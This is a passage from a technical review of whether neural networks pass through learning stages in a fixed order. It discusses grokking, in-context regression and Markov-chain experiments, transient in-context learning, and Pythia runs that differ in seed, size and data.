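The researchers fitted one model to all 40 runs, so state 2 refers to the same range of statistics in each. This solves part of the labelling problem, because they can compare states between runs. But they rescaled each run's statistics separately before fitting, so a state describes where a run stands relative to its own course, and two networks with equally large weights may be in different states.

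Hu and colleagues' first task was modular addition, in which a one-layer transformer adds two whole numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the possible sums and tested it on others. Networks trained on this task show grokking, which means they first memorise the training sums while failing on new ones, then much later, and often suddenly, get the new ones right.

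The seed changed when networks learned to answer new sums, with some learning thousands of epochs before others. Hu and colleagues describe three routes through the map of training states, all starting in state 1 and reaching low loss in state 3.

| Route | Speed among the three runs | Change in the overall size of the weights on leaving state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 | Fastest | Falls by 1.68 standard deviations |
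| 1 → 2 → 3 | Intermediate | Falls by 0.59 |
| 1 → 5 → 2 → 3 | Slowest | Falls by 2.08 |

In the fastest run, the weights shrank by an intermediate amount after the network had memorised the training sums. In the slower runs, they shrank too little or too much at first. Other researchers had already linked the size of the weights to grokking, and Hu and colleagues consider their result consistent with the idea that a network generalises once its weights reach a suitable size.

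Two of the three routes would violate Piaget's criterion, since one skips state 5 and another skips both 5 and 2. But the states that any two routes share come in the same order in both.

However, the skipped states are probably not stages of learning. The networks start in state 1 and memorise the training sums while still in it, so the map has no boundary for the first big change in what they can do. The map does show a move from state 5 to state 2, but this is a change in weight statistics that nobody has connected to a new ability. If we define stages by what the network can do, all three runs passed through the same two in the same order, first memorising and then generalising.

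This agreement is not very informative, because the way the stages are measured nearly guarantees their order. A network that has found the general rule also gets the training sums right, so it can't reach high accuracy on new sums long before it does on the training sums. The time between the two can vary.

The other grokking task produced a similar map. The input was a row of 40 binary digits, only three of which determined the answer, and the network had to learn which three. Slow runs went from state 2 to state 0 to state 5, and fast ones went directly from 2 to 5. The weights grew at first on the slow route and shrank on the fast one.

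### Detours

Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs converge without visiting it and runs that spend a larger share of their time in it tend to converge later. A run converges when its accuracy on held-out examples first passes a threshold. To check the second condition, they used linear regression to relate a run's convergence time to the share of its checkpoints in each state. By this definition, states 2 and 5 are detours in modular addition, and state 0 is a detour in the task with 40 digits.

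When only some runs pass through a state, it can be described as a detour those runs take or as a stage the other runs skip. The networks that skip it learn fastest, whereas Piaget's tradition would regard a child who skipped a stage as an anomaly.

The word suggests that the state delays learning, which the regression can't establish. A run that converges late must have spent the extra time in some state, so any optional state that comes before convergence is likely to pass the second condition, whether it causes the delay or merely occurs during it. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that the shares of time spent in each state account for 98 per cent of the variation in convergence time in modular addition. Hu and colleagues point out that they were not forecasting, since the calculation uses the states from the whole run.

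### Adding and removing forks

Hu and colleagues trained 40 copies of ResNet18, a standard image classification network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. All 40 followed the same route through five states, and their weights grew at each move from one state to the next. Forty simpler networks trained to read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection also shared a single route. If no run in 40 departs from a route, the true rate of departure is probably below about 7 per cent, a much tighter limit than five seeds can give.

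Hu and colleagues changed the networks but kept the tasks the same to test whether arithmetic puzzles, unlike photographs, make training sensitive to the seed.

They removed two features from ResNet18 that make training more stable. Batch normalisation rescales the activity inside the network using averages over the current batch, and residual connections add a layer's input to its output. Without these features, the map forked as soon as the networks left their initial state, state 3. Of the 40 runs, 29 moved from there to state 2 and converged after 3,530 steps on average. Twelve moved to state 1, which counted as a detour, and converged after 7,260 steps on average. The counts add up to 41 because a run could enter state 1, return to state 3 and then leave for state 2.

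Hu and colleagues then tried the opposite with modular addition. The original network had no layer normalisation, which rescales activity separately for each input. They added it and reduced the batch size from 2,048 to 256, although one caption mentions a lower learning rate instead. The networks learned about 30 times faster, and all followed the same route through three states. They still memorised and generalised in different states, but the gap between the two was far shorter.

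| Task | States | Map | Average difference between runs | Variation in convergence time accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 6 | Forks | 0.496 | 98% |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 3 | One route | 0.038 | 51% |
| Three digits out of 40 | 6 | Forks | 0.183 | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | One route | 0.028 | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 5 | Forks | 0.806 | 91% |
| MNIST | 6 | One route | 0.063 | 5% |

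The fourth column shows how much two runs differ in the way they divide their time among the states, and would be zero if every run divided it identically. Removing two features made the runs on the photographs differ from one another more than the original runs on modular addition did.

Hu and colleagues made both changes together in each experiment, so they can't say which one mattered. Any claim about whether training depends on the seed has to specify the network and the settings as well as the task. If 40 networks pass through the same stages in the same order, that may show only that their designers chose settings that make training stable.

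The stabilised runs are also relevant to the test that Gibson proposed for children, in which a researcher tries to show that a later skill can follow an earlier one without delay. In these runs, a change of settings removed most of the delay between memorising and generalising, so the task itself did not require most of the delay seen in the original networks.

Some forks don't show up in performance. Hu and colleagues also fitted a map to five published training runs of BERT, a language model, with different seeds. Two runs took one branch and three took the other. The average weight moved in opposite directions on the two branches before ending at about the same value, while the loss fell at roughly the same rate in all five runs. These models are known to differ in gender bias and in how well they adapt to new tasks, but nobody has connected those differences to the branches.

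### What each method can miss

A hidden Markov model can show a branch because it labels every run with states from the same list. If two groups of runs pass through different ranges of statistics, the map of states branches. Pauses in the LLC can show an extra or missing stage boundary, as they did in LM5, but they can't show that two stages swapped order, because Hoogland and colleagues numbered the stages by position.

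Training too few networks can also hide a route. In the destabilised image networks, 28 of the 40 runs never took the slow branch. A researcher who trained only five would have had about a one in six chance of missing that branch and reporting a single route. Hu and colleagues recommend using many seeds for this reason, and note that the most revealing runs in their grokking experiments were the few that learned unusually fast.

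The states themselves are harder to interpret because the method always produces separate states, even if the network changes gradually. Hu and colleagues describe learning on CIFAR-100 as smooth, yet their hidden Markov model divided it into five states. The number of states also depends on the measurements and the method. When Hu and colleagues fitted the model to modular addition using only the overall size of the weights, the best version had 15 states instead of six. A simpler way of grouping checkpoints, which ignores their order in time, used all 16 groups it was allowed. Like the balance-scale simulations, these runs may contain no sudden changes at the boundaries between states.

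A more serious limitation is that weight statistics can fail to reflect what a network has learned. Suppose one network learns to use weight before distance on the balance-scale task, and a second network is an exact copy except that the connections from the two kinds of input are swapped. The second would learn the two skills in the opposite order, yet 12 of the 14 statistics would be identical at every checkpoint. The other two depend on the sum of the numbers along the diagonal of each table of weights, so they might differ, but not in a way that reveals which skill came first. A map built from these statistics could easily show both networks following one route even though they learned the skills in opposite orders.

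The single route on CIFAR-100 is therefore compatible with many different orders of learning. Two networks' weights might grow in the same way even if one network learns to recognise trees before fish and the other does the reverse. To find out whether the order varied, Hu and colleagues would have had to record accuracy on each category and compare the order in which these accuracies began to rise in each run.

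The opposite error is also possible, because two networks can compute the same thing with weights of different sizes. A map may then fork even though their abilities appear in the same order. The forks in modular addition may be of this kind, since the three featured runs differ in their weights and speed but all memorise before they generalise.

Combining the strengths of the two studies would take little computing time. Each extra seed of the two-layer language model took about an hour and a half to train on Google's specialised chips, so 40 seeds would take about 60 hours. Researchers could then apply the measurements used to identify LM1 to LM4 to every run, record when each change began, and count how often common sequences came after induction heads instead of before them.

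## Changing the task distribution in in-context learning experiments

Changing the random seed gives a different learner in the same environment, but Piaget's criterion also requires the stages to keep the same order when the environment changes. In-context learning suits this test because researchers can generate the tasks themselves and change one feature at a time. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression experiment, every training sequence had a new hidden rule. If the rules come from a finite list instead, the network can solve the problem in a second way, and the length of the list affects which stages appear.

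### Two solutions to one regression problem

Suppose a researcher draws *M* hidden rules, or tasks, at random and keeps them fixed. Each task *t* is a list of numbers, and each training sequence uses one of the *M* tasks with fresh inputs and noise. The network has to estimate *t* from the earlier examples in the sequence, then apply the estimate to the next input.

Ridge regression does this for any task, whether or not it is on the list:

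*t̂* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

The rows of *X* are the inputs so far, *y* contains their answers, σ² is the variance of the noise and *I* is the identity matrix. The σ² term pulls the estimate towards zero, which matters most when there are few examples.

The other solution is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. It averages the *M* training tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

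*t̂* = Σₘ *w*ₘ*t*ₘ, where *w*ₘ ∝ exp(−*E*ₘ/2σ²)

*E*ₘ is the sum of task *m*'s squared errors on the examples so far, and the weights add up to 1. A network can use this method only if it has memorised the tasks in some way.

Suppose each task is a single number, the two training tasks are 1 and −1, and σ² is 0.125. The network is given one example, with input 1 and answer 0.5. Ridge regression estimates the task as 0.5/1.125, or 0.44. For dMMSE, the squared errors are 0.25 for task 1 and 2.25 for task −1, so it puts nearly all the weight on 1 and estimates the task as 0.999. If the next input is 2, ridge regression predicts 0.89 and dMMSE predicts 2.00.

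dMMSE correctly treats 0.5 as a noisy answer from task 1 if the sequence came from the training list. But if the sequence came from a new task with *t* = 0.5, ridge regression is much more accurate, estimating 0.496 after 15 identical examples while dMMSE still gives 1. dMMSE has the lowest possible training loss for any finite list, but its advantage shrinks as the list grows, because a long enough list covers the possible tasks densely.

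### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on lists of tasks of different lengths and compared their predictions with those of dMMSE and ridge regression. Each task had eight hidden numbers, and each sequence had up to 16 examples. With up to about 64 tasks, their eight-layer network closely matched dMMSE, so it did well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With longer lists, its predictions shifted from dMMSE towards ridge regression.

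Raventós and colleagues then trained the networks on more sequences for each task without adding tasks. This brought the predictions closer to dMMSE with up to 16,384 tasks, but closer to ridge regression with 32,768, even though dMMSE would have given a lower training loss. They call the number of tasks at which the effect changes direction the task-diversity threshold.

A smaller, four-layer network had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. When it was trained on fewer tasks than this, the distance between its predictions and those of ridge regression first fell, then rose as the network approached dMMSE. The distance was smallest at a training step roughly proportional to *M*^0.47, where *M* is the number of tasks, so with four times as many tasks the network took almost twice as long to reach that point. Above the threshold, the distance fell throughout training. Training for four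 times as long did not move the threshold.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the count of hidden numbers in a task doubled. Adding layers to the small network also raised the threshold, while weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, lowered it. The same list of tasks can therefore lead one network to dMMSE and leave another at ridge regression.

### Passing through the general solution

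In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) examined these routes at 24 levels of task diversity, from a single task to an unlimited number. Their main network had two layers and 2.65 million weights, and trained for 150,000 steps. They tested each run on new tasks at 2,203 checkpoints. The loss on new tasks falls as a network approaches ridge regression and rises again when the network goes on to dMMSE.

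| Number of tasks, *M* | Course of training | Under Piaget's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | Straight to dMMSE | Skipped the general solution |
| 6, 8 | A partial approach to ridge regression, then dMMSE | Unclear |
| 16 to 128 | Close to ridge regression, then dMMSE | Full order |
| 182, 256 | Towards ridge regression, then part of the way to dMMSE | Unfinished |
| 362 or more | Straight to ridge regression, where it stayed | Stopped early, which is allowed |

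For *M* = 1, there is only one rule, so the best prediction ignores the examples and the network never needs to learn in context, which explains the skip. The loss on new tasks was lowest at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks and at about step 14,700 with 128 tasks, so the general solution lasted longer when there were more tasks. The networks with 182 and 256 tasks were still improving slowly when training ended and might have improved further.

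The skips show that a network can behave like dMMSE without first behaving like ridge regression, so this order is not a measurement sequence in Brainerd's sense. With so many checkpoints, the networks with the shortest lists are unlikely to have passed through the general solution unnoticed.

There is much less evidence on seeds. Carroll and colleagues report one run at each level of diversity, and all the runs of the main network began from the same weights. The task lists were also nested, so the list of 32 included every task on the list of 24. The seven runs from 16 to 128 tasks all took the same route, but because of this overlap and the shared weights, they are not independent tests. The experiment isolates the effect of *M* well, but it can't show how often a new seed would change the route. Three smaller versions of the network behaved in much the same way, with slightly lower thresholds.

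They also plotted how each run's predictions changed, and the paths of the middle group bent towards ridge regression before turning towards dMMSE. They point out that such plots can show bends even for a random walk, so they trusted this bend only because the loss on new tasks changed direction at the same time. All these measurements are of the networks' predictions, and a network can give nearly the same answers as ridge regression without calculating them that way.

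The thresholds in the two studies are far apart. With 1,024 tasks, the four-layer network that Raventós and colleagues trained approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, while Carroll and colleagues' main network stayed close to it. The two studies used the same number of hidden numbers and the same number of examples, but they differed in noise, architecture and training settings, so we can't tell which difference explains the gap.

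### Why the general solution gives way, and why it sometimes doesn't

Carroll and colleagues explain the routes with the free-energy formula, in which a solution's loss trades off against its complexity, λ. On a short list, dMMSE is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so a learner should go straight to it. On a longer list, dMMSE is still more accurate but also more complex, because there are more tasks to memorise. The learner should then reach ridge regression first and switch to dMMSE as training data accumulate. Their estimates of the LLC partly fit this explanation. For networks that ended at dMMSE, the estimate rose with *M* and passed the value for ridge regression at around the list lengths where the detour began. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, and they suspect that those networks only approximated dMMSE.

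The formula also implies that a Bayesian learner with enough data should always end at dMMSE, which has a lower loss for every finite list of tasks. But networks above the threshold show no sign of leaving ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may be too small to memorise so many tasks, may need more training, or may lose the ability to change. The last explanation has some support, since many weights in similar networks shrink to zero at about the stage of training when the change would be due. Gradient descent may also not follow the Bayesian pattern, and they leave the question open.

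*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) argues for the Bayesian view in a different problem, where the data are a mixture of topics. In its solvable model, a learner with a moderate amount of data can adapt to any topic, and it specialises in the training topics only with more data. The paper concludes that the general solution must fade as the corpus grows, unless a limit on parameters or training keeps the learner from specialising. That exception could apply to the networks above the threshold, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a network that never specialised was too small or trained too briefly.

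Training on fewer tasks can remove the general phase in solvable models too. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) compares training on 10 and on 100 tasks. The training loss fell in both cases, but the loss on new tasks rose during training with 10 tasks and fell with 100.

The range of the tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), the hidden rules all pointed within 45 degrees of a central direction. Early in training, the network performed about as well as one given only the part of each input along that direction. It learned to use the other directions later. One specialised solution gave way to another, so whether the early stage is general or specialised also depends on the tasks.

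### Single tokens before pairs

Unlike regression, the task in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) has a middle step between ignoring the examples and using them properly. Each training sequence comes from a new Markov chain, a process in which the next token depends only on the current one, according to a fixed table of probabilities. The network has to work out the table from the sequence.

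Suppose the sequence so far is A B A B A B A. A learner that counts single tokens finds three Bs among seven tokens and gives B a probability of about 43 per cent. A learner that counts pairs finds that B has followed A all three times. With two possible tokens, the best estimate is

(times B followed A + 1) / (times anything followed A + 2) = 4/5

The single-token count is called a unigram and the pair count a bigram. Two-layer transformers first gave every token the same probability, then matched the unigram strategy during a long plateau in the loss, and then quickly switched to the bigram strategy. By the end of training, their attention heads worked like the induction circuit in Hoogland and colleagues' language model. When each token depended on the previous two tokens instead of one, a transformer with three heads per layer went through four stages, with a trigram stage after the bigram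 stage.

Edelman and colleagues trained ten two-layer networks with different seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the training data. The runs were consistent except in the exact timing of the drops in loss. With no exceptions in ten runs, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 26 per cent. The comparison across seeds uses only the loss, but the loss is more informative here than it was for language, because the height of the plateau can be checked against the known loss of the unigram strategy.

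The stage of equal probabilities takes little or no learning, since a network that has learned nothing also gives roughly equal probabilities. The unigram stage is more interesting, and the researchers changed the data to test whether networks need it. With two tokens, they could choose chains in which both are about equally common in the long run. For example, if A follows B nine times in ten and B follows A nine times in ten, each token makes up half of the sequence, so counting pairs helps a great deal in predicting the next token, but counting single tokens doesn't help.

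Networks trained on such chains learned the bigram strategy much faster, even when tested on ordinary chains, and they showed no long plateau. Edelman and colleagues describe the unigram stage as skipped, though their curves show only that the plateau became short, so a brief unigram phase might remain. Either way, networks do not have to complete the unigram stage first, and that stage seems to delay the bigram solution.

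This is the opposite of the staircase functions in Abbe and colleagues' theory, where each easy term makes the next one easier to find. The sequence also fails Piaget's criterion of integration, since the bigram strategy does not build on the unigram one. Stages can therefore come in a fixed order even if one hinders the next.

Architecture can also eliminate the sequence or end it early. A one-layer transformer never got much beyond unigrams, even with eight times as much training. A simplified two-layer model, which could represent both strategies, spent far less time on unigrams than the full transformer did and may have skipped them entirely.

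### Four strategies on a finite list of chains

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) combined the two kinds of experiment. Its sequences also came from Markov chains, but from a fixed list of 4 to 2,048 chains, which usually had ten possible tokens. A network has four possible strategies, since it can memorise the chains or work from the context alone, and in either case it can use single tokens or pairs.

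| | Uses single tokens | Uses pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, from memorised chains | Finds the chains whose typical token frequencies fit the context, then averages their tables | Finds the chains whose transitions fit the context, then averages their tables |
| Inference, from the context alone | Predicts tokens in proportion to how often they have occurred | Predicts tokens in proportion to how often they have followed the current one |

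Retrieval by pairs corresponds to dMMSE and inference by pairs to ridge regression. To find out which strategy a network was using, Park and colleagues shuffled the tokens in its input, which harms only strategies that use pairs. They also tested whether its predictions for an unfamiliar chain were closer to the training chains than to another random set. To check further, they modeled the predictions as a weighted mixture of the four strategies, which fit almost perfectly. The weights changed gradually in some periods and abruptly in others. A stage in this experiment is therefore a period when one strategy has most of the weight, and the change from one stage to the next can be gradual.

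Networks trained on few chains used retrieval, and those trained on many used inference. Networks trained on a medium number started with retrieval, changed to inference, and slowly went back to retrieval. Park and colleagues could reconstruct the transition tables of the training chains from the network's neurons after it went back to retrieval, but not during the inference phase.

Whether the general solution came before the specialised one here depends on how finely we define the stages. If we count all retrieval as one stage, it came first and then returned. If we separate retrieval by single tokens from retrieval by pairs, inference by pairs came before retrieval by pairs, just as ridge regression came before dMMSE.

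The order also changed between settings. With 64 chains, a network went from single-token inference to pair-based inference and then to pair-based retrieval. With 128 chains and learned position encodings, a network relied on single-token retrieval for a long time before either pair-based strategy gained much weight. Because the number of chains and the position encoding both differed, it isn't clear which changed the order.

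Three other changes removed phases or made them harder to reach.

- When the network was four times as wide, inference by pairs appeared only with at least 1,024 chains, 16 times as many as before. A wider network can presumably memorise more chains.
- When there were only two possible tokens, inference by pairs almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains, because the chains were so easy to memorise.
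- When each token recorded a transition as well as a state, single-token retrieval disappeared. Counting the new tokens already gives the counts of pairs, so the network no longer needed a special attention head to find them.

The change to the tokens is especially informative because it left the underlying chains the same. If it removes a stage, that stage came from how the researchers represented the chains as tokens, not from the chains themselves.

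*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), a later study of the same kind of problem, found a more uniform beginning. Early predictions were closest to single-token inference at essentially every number of chains. With enough chains, the network then moved sharply to inference by pairs without passing through memorisation, which agrees with the run on 64 chains. Park and colleagues also found that networks used single tokens before pairs, but at medium diversity they report early retrieval of memorised chains, which the later study did not find.

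### In-context learning that fades

In regression, the general solution fades because a more accurate one is available. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that in-context learning can fade even when it is enough to solve the training task completely.

Their networks saw eight pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label a ninth picture. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so a network could copy the label from the context. But each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could also memorise the labels, which the researchers call in-weights learning.

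The researchers used separate tests for in-context and in-weights learning. To measure in-context learning, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters in each sequence, so memorised labels were useless. To measure in-weights learning, they left the correct character out of the context. Accuracy on the in-context test rose well above chance and later declined, while accuracy on the in-weights test slowly increased and the training loss kept falling. Earlier work with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, whereas most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps. A researcher who stops training too soon may therefore mistake a temporary stage for the final one.

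A loss like this violates integration, because the later stage undoes the earlier one instead of building on it, but it doesn't violate invariant sequence, since the order of onsets stays the same. Guttman scaling, which relies on testing at a single time, would give the wrong order, because a network tested late would pass the in-weights test and fail the in-context one.

Singh and colleagues ran every setting with two seeds and saw no qualitative difference between the seeds. In-context learning also faded at every depth they tried, and it still faded when they replaced the pictures with word representations from language models. Changing the data had larger effects. With more characters to learn, in-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more slowly, perhaps because each character appeared less often and was harder to memorise.

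The experiments also varied how common each character was, making the frequency of the *k*-th most common character proportional to *k*^(−α). At α = 1, in-context learning arrived much later and then faded slowly. At α = 2, it never appeared, so changing only how often each character occurred was enough to make networks skip this stage. Among 1,600 characters, the most common one would make up about 13 per cent of the data at α = 1 and about 61 per cent at α = 2, where a network can therefore do well by memorising a few labels.

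L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the fading of in-context learning and seemed to prevent it at some strengths. In-weights learning then seemed to fade instead. If that result holds up, which skill lasts depends on a training setting unrelated to the data.

Singh and others returned to the question in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025). They argue that the two strategies compete but also help each other develop, and that in-context learning comes first because networks learn it faster. It fades because the other strategy has a lasting advantage on these data. When they changed the data so that the examples in the context matched the one to be labelled, the advantage disappeared and in-context learning persisted.

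*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that fading can happen without any such interaction between circuits. It derives the effect mathematically for models whose internal features stay fixed during training, so no circuits can form. These models learn simple statistics of the task distribution before more complicated ones. Competition between circuits may still be the cause of fading in transformers.

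### Which steps kept their order

| Change | Order that held | Stage skipped | Order that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of regression tasks | Ridge regression before dMMSE, where both appeared | Ridge regression, with four tasks or fewer | None |
| Chains with equally common tokens | None left to compare | Unigrams, or nearly so | None |
| Number of chains and encoding of position | Single tokens before pairs | Inference by pairs, with few chains | Retrieval or inference at the start |
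| Tokens that record transitions | Not reported | Retrieval by single tokens | Not reported |
| Unequal class frequencies | In-context learning before it fades, at α = 1 | In-context learning, at α = 2 | None |
| L2 regularisation | Not reported | None | Which skill fades |

Networks in these experiments skip stages much more often than they reverse them, partly because training generally lowers the training loss. Moving from dMMSE back to ridge regression, or from pairs back to single tokens, would raise it. The experiments were therefore unlikely to show a reversal, so the absence of reversals is weak evidence that the order is fixed.

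A network is more likely to learn two strategies in a different order when they do about equally well on the training data, or when which one does better depends on the data. The changes in order occurred in such cases. Copying a label and remembering it both solve the character task, and whether memorised chains are useful early on depends on how many there are and how easily the network can store them.

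## Language models across seeds, sizes, architectures and training data

Researchers who study language models choose some skills, test saved checkpoints on them, and compare models that differ in seed, size, architecture or training text. Unlike in the in-context learning experiments, they can't control how often each task occurs, because the models train on billions of words of ordinary text and nobody has a full list of the skills needed to predict it.

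### Grammar scores in small models

Choshen and colleagues made an early comparison across seeds and sizes, using their 67 tests of English grammar. They trained four copies of a very small, four-layer version of GPT-2, a transformer language model, each with a different seed, and one copy of a 12-layer version. From about 10,000 steps onward, the scores of the four small copies were highly correlated. The correlation between the two sizes was above 0.9 when the models were equally good at predicting text.

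The two sizes also tended to choose the same sentence in each pair. Researchers often measure such agreement with κ (kappa), which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p* − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

Here *p* is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and *p*₀ is the share expected if their answers were unrelated. For the two sizes, κ was 0.83. If each sentence in a pair is equally likely to be chosen, the models agreed on about 92 per cent of the pairs.

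Choshen and colleagues trained three more copies of their small model on web pages, film subtitles and news instead of Wikipedia and books. Changing the text lowered the correlations more than changing the seed did, though the effect shrank as training went on. They also compared the small model with finished models from other groups. It was more similar to a recurrent network, which reads text word by word and has no attention heads, than to the largest GPT-2, which shares its architecture. The recurrent network had also learned from Wikipedia, which might have explained the similarity, but when they retrained the small model on the same kind of text as the largest GPT-2, the largest GPT-2 was still the least similar.

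These are correlations between scores at matched points in training, so they don't establish when any model learned a skill. A model can also pass some of the tests without having learned any grammar. One that uses only word frequency gets seven of the 67 tests entirely right and eight entirely wrong, and always preferring "he" or "she" to "himself" or "herself" gives a perfect score on another. On a few tests like this one, the small GPT-2 did well early on and got worse later. If we treated its first good score as the onset of the skill, we would be recording when it picked up a crude rule that it later lost.

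### Fifty runs of one design

The research group EleutherAI has released a family of language models called Pythia, together with their checkpoints and training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of ten seeds per size. Every run lasted 143,000 steps and produced 154 checkpoints. The seed changed both the starting weights and the batches of text. The program shuffled whole documents before cutting them into sequences, so the sequences themselves differed slightly between runs, as did their order.

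At every size, accuracy improved most after about step 1,000 on the multiple-choice tests that models this small could do at all. Van der Wal and colleagues also compared each run's answers with those of the run that used seed 0. Agreement, measured by κ, peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On questions with four equally popular answers, two models agree 78 per cent of the time at a κ of 0.7 and 63 per cent of the time at a κ of 0.5. The researchers suspect that the early peak arose because all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers.

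Two runs with nearly equal accuracy could therefore disagree on more than a third of the questions even if they learned skills in the same order. For example, both might begin to answer science questions at the same step but learn different facts.

Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read seven kinds of information from the models' internal activity, including parts of speech, names and the topic of a text. The classifiers began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. Accuracy curves from models of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. But they joined the curves for all seven tasks end to end before correlating them, so a shared rise, together with stable gaps between easy and hard tasks, could produce nearly all of that correlation. We can't tell from it whether models always learn parts of speech before names.

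### Two runs that left the common path

Van der Wal and colleagues fitted hidden Markov models to statistics of the weights, as Hu and colleagues had done with smaller networks. They used five states at every size. In 48 of the 50 runs, the states followed one another in a single line. The two exceptions, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, entered state 2 too early, never reached state 3, and later returned to earlier states.

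The same two runs had sudden jumps in their loss, and they were the only ones whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Their weights began to depart from the usual path long before their accuracy dropped. Two of the ten runs at this size behaved this way, so the true rate could be as high as about 50 per cent, and a researcher who trains only one model of this size can't assume it is typical. On the map, both runs skipped a state and then went backwards, but nobody has matched the states to skills.

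The other 48 runs moved between states at similar times. At each size, the average run entered its last state between steps 94,000 and 114,000. However, all 50 runs used the same learning-rate schedule, which rose until about step 2,000 and then fell for the rest of training. The rate at which the models' internal representations changed roughly followed this schedule. The shared schedule could therefore make the weights of the 48 runs change together even if the runs were learning different things. Ruling this out would require repeating the runs with a different schedule.

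### Starting weights and data order, one at a time

In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used extra runs of the 160-million-weight Pythia model to separate the effects of the two things a new seed changes. Three runs differed only in their starting weights, and three only in data order.

Nishida and colleagues asked which texts move a model towards the weights it will have when training ends. If *w*\* stands for those final weights, the contribution of one training step is

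‖*w*\* − *w*(*t*)‖² − ‖*w*\* − *w*(*t* + 1)‖²

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which is currently 0 and will be 1 at the end of training. A step that raises it to 0.1 reduces its squared distance from the final value from 1 to 0.81, so the step contributes 0.19. A step to −0.1 contributes −0.21. The researchers estimated a similar figure for individual pieces of text and sorted them into 26 subjects. Early in training, literature was relatively prominent among the texts that contributed most, and science and computing were common among those that contributed least, but this pattern later reversed.

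This shift from literature to science recurred in 18 sets of runs and sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, except in one of the two unstable runs at 410 million. Several of the changes came earlier in larger models. The curves were highly consistent when only the starting weights changed, and varied somewhat more when only the data order changed. That difference could be due to chance, since there were only three runs of each kind, but the starting weights also mattered least in the grammar study.

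The shift from literature to science describes a path through the weights and may have little to do with the order in which a model learns literary and scientific skills. In a second analysis, Nishida and colleagues scored the same texts by how much each helped the model predict text on a chosen subject, and the shift didn't consistently appear. The first method also scores every text using the final weights of the same training run. When they used a much earlier checkpoint instead, the ranking of texts changed markedly.

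### Word frequencies before context

A closer comparison of the Pythia seeds suggests why their answers agreed most early on. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, took five seeds at each of the five sizes and compared the probabilities that they gave to every possible next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

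KL(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. If one model gives "mat" a probability of 0.8 and "floor" 0.2, and another gives each 0.5, the divergence from the first to the second is 0.19 (using natural logarithms).

| Steps | Differences between seeds | What the models predict from |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Hardly change | Nothing yet, since all tokens are about equally probable |
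| 16–256 | Shrink sharply | How common each token is |
| 256–2,000 | Grow sharply | Context, which each run uses in its own way |
| After 2,000 | Shrink slowly in larger models | Context, including material from much earlier in the text |

Models trained from different seeds were most alike when they were predicting common words and mostly ignoring context. Such models would tend to prefer whichever answer's words are more common, which fits the suspicion about shared wrong answers, although κ peaked somewhat later. The models then became less alike as they kept getting better at predicting text, and the smallest models never became more alike again. By the end of training, the models differed more on rare words than they had at the start, but much less on common words and grammatical words such as "the".

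This is better evidence of a shared order than the maps of weight statistics, because Fehlauer and colleagues identified the early stages by how close each model's predictions were to equal probabilities and to token frequencies. The first stage takes no learning, so the informative result is that models of every size learned token frequencies before they made much use of context. The timing is harder to interpret, since the third stage ended at about the step where the learning rate stopped rising, and they acknowledge that the rising rate may have affected the early stages. They found a similar late pattern in a set of BERT models, but those had no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000, so the first two stages couldn't be observed.

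In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) followed the sequence further, comparing 1,418 checkpoints with n-gram models. An n-gram model uses counts of sequences of *n* words, so a 1-gram model uses only how common each word is. They tested the models on about 78,000 words, each in a sentence that none of the models had trained on.

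In every model family, the correlation with 1-grams peaked first, and the correlations with longer sequences peaked later, up to five words, the longest that Michaelov and colleagues tried. They then calculated how much each model relied on word frequency, 5-grams, and whether a word's meaning resembled that of its context. They describe three phases.

1. Reliance on word frequency rises sharply and resemblance in meaning begins to matter, while 5-grams contribute nothing.
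2. Reliance on word frequency falls and reliance on 5-grams rises.
3. Both changes slow down.

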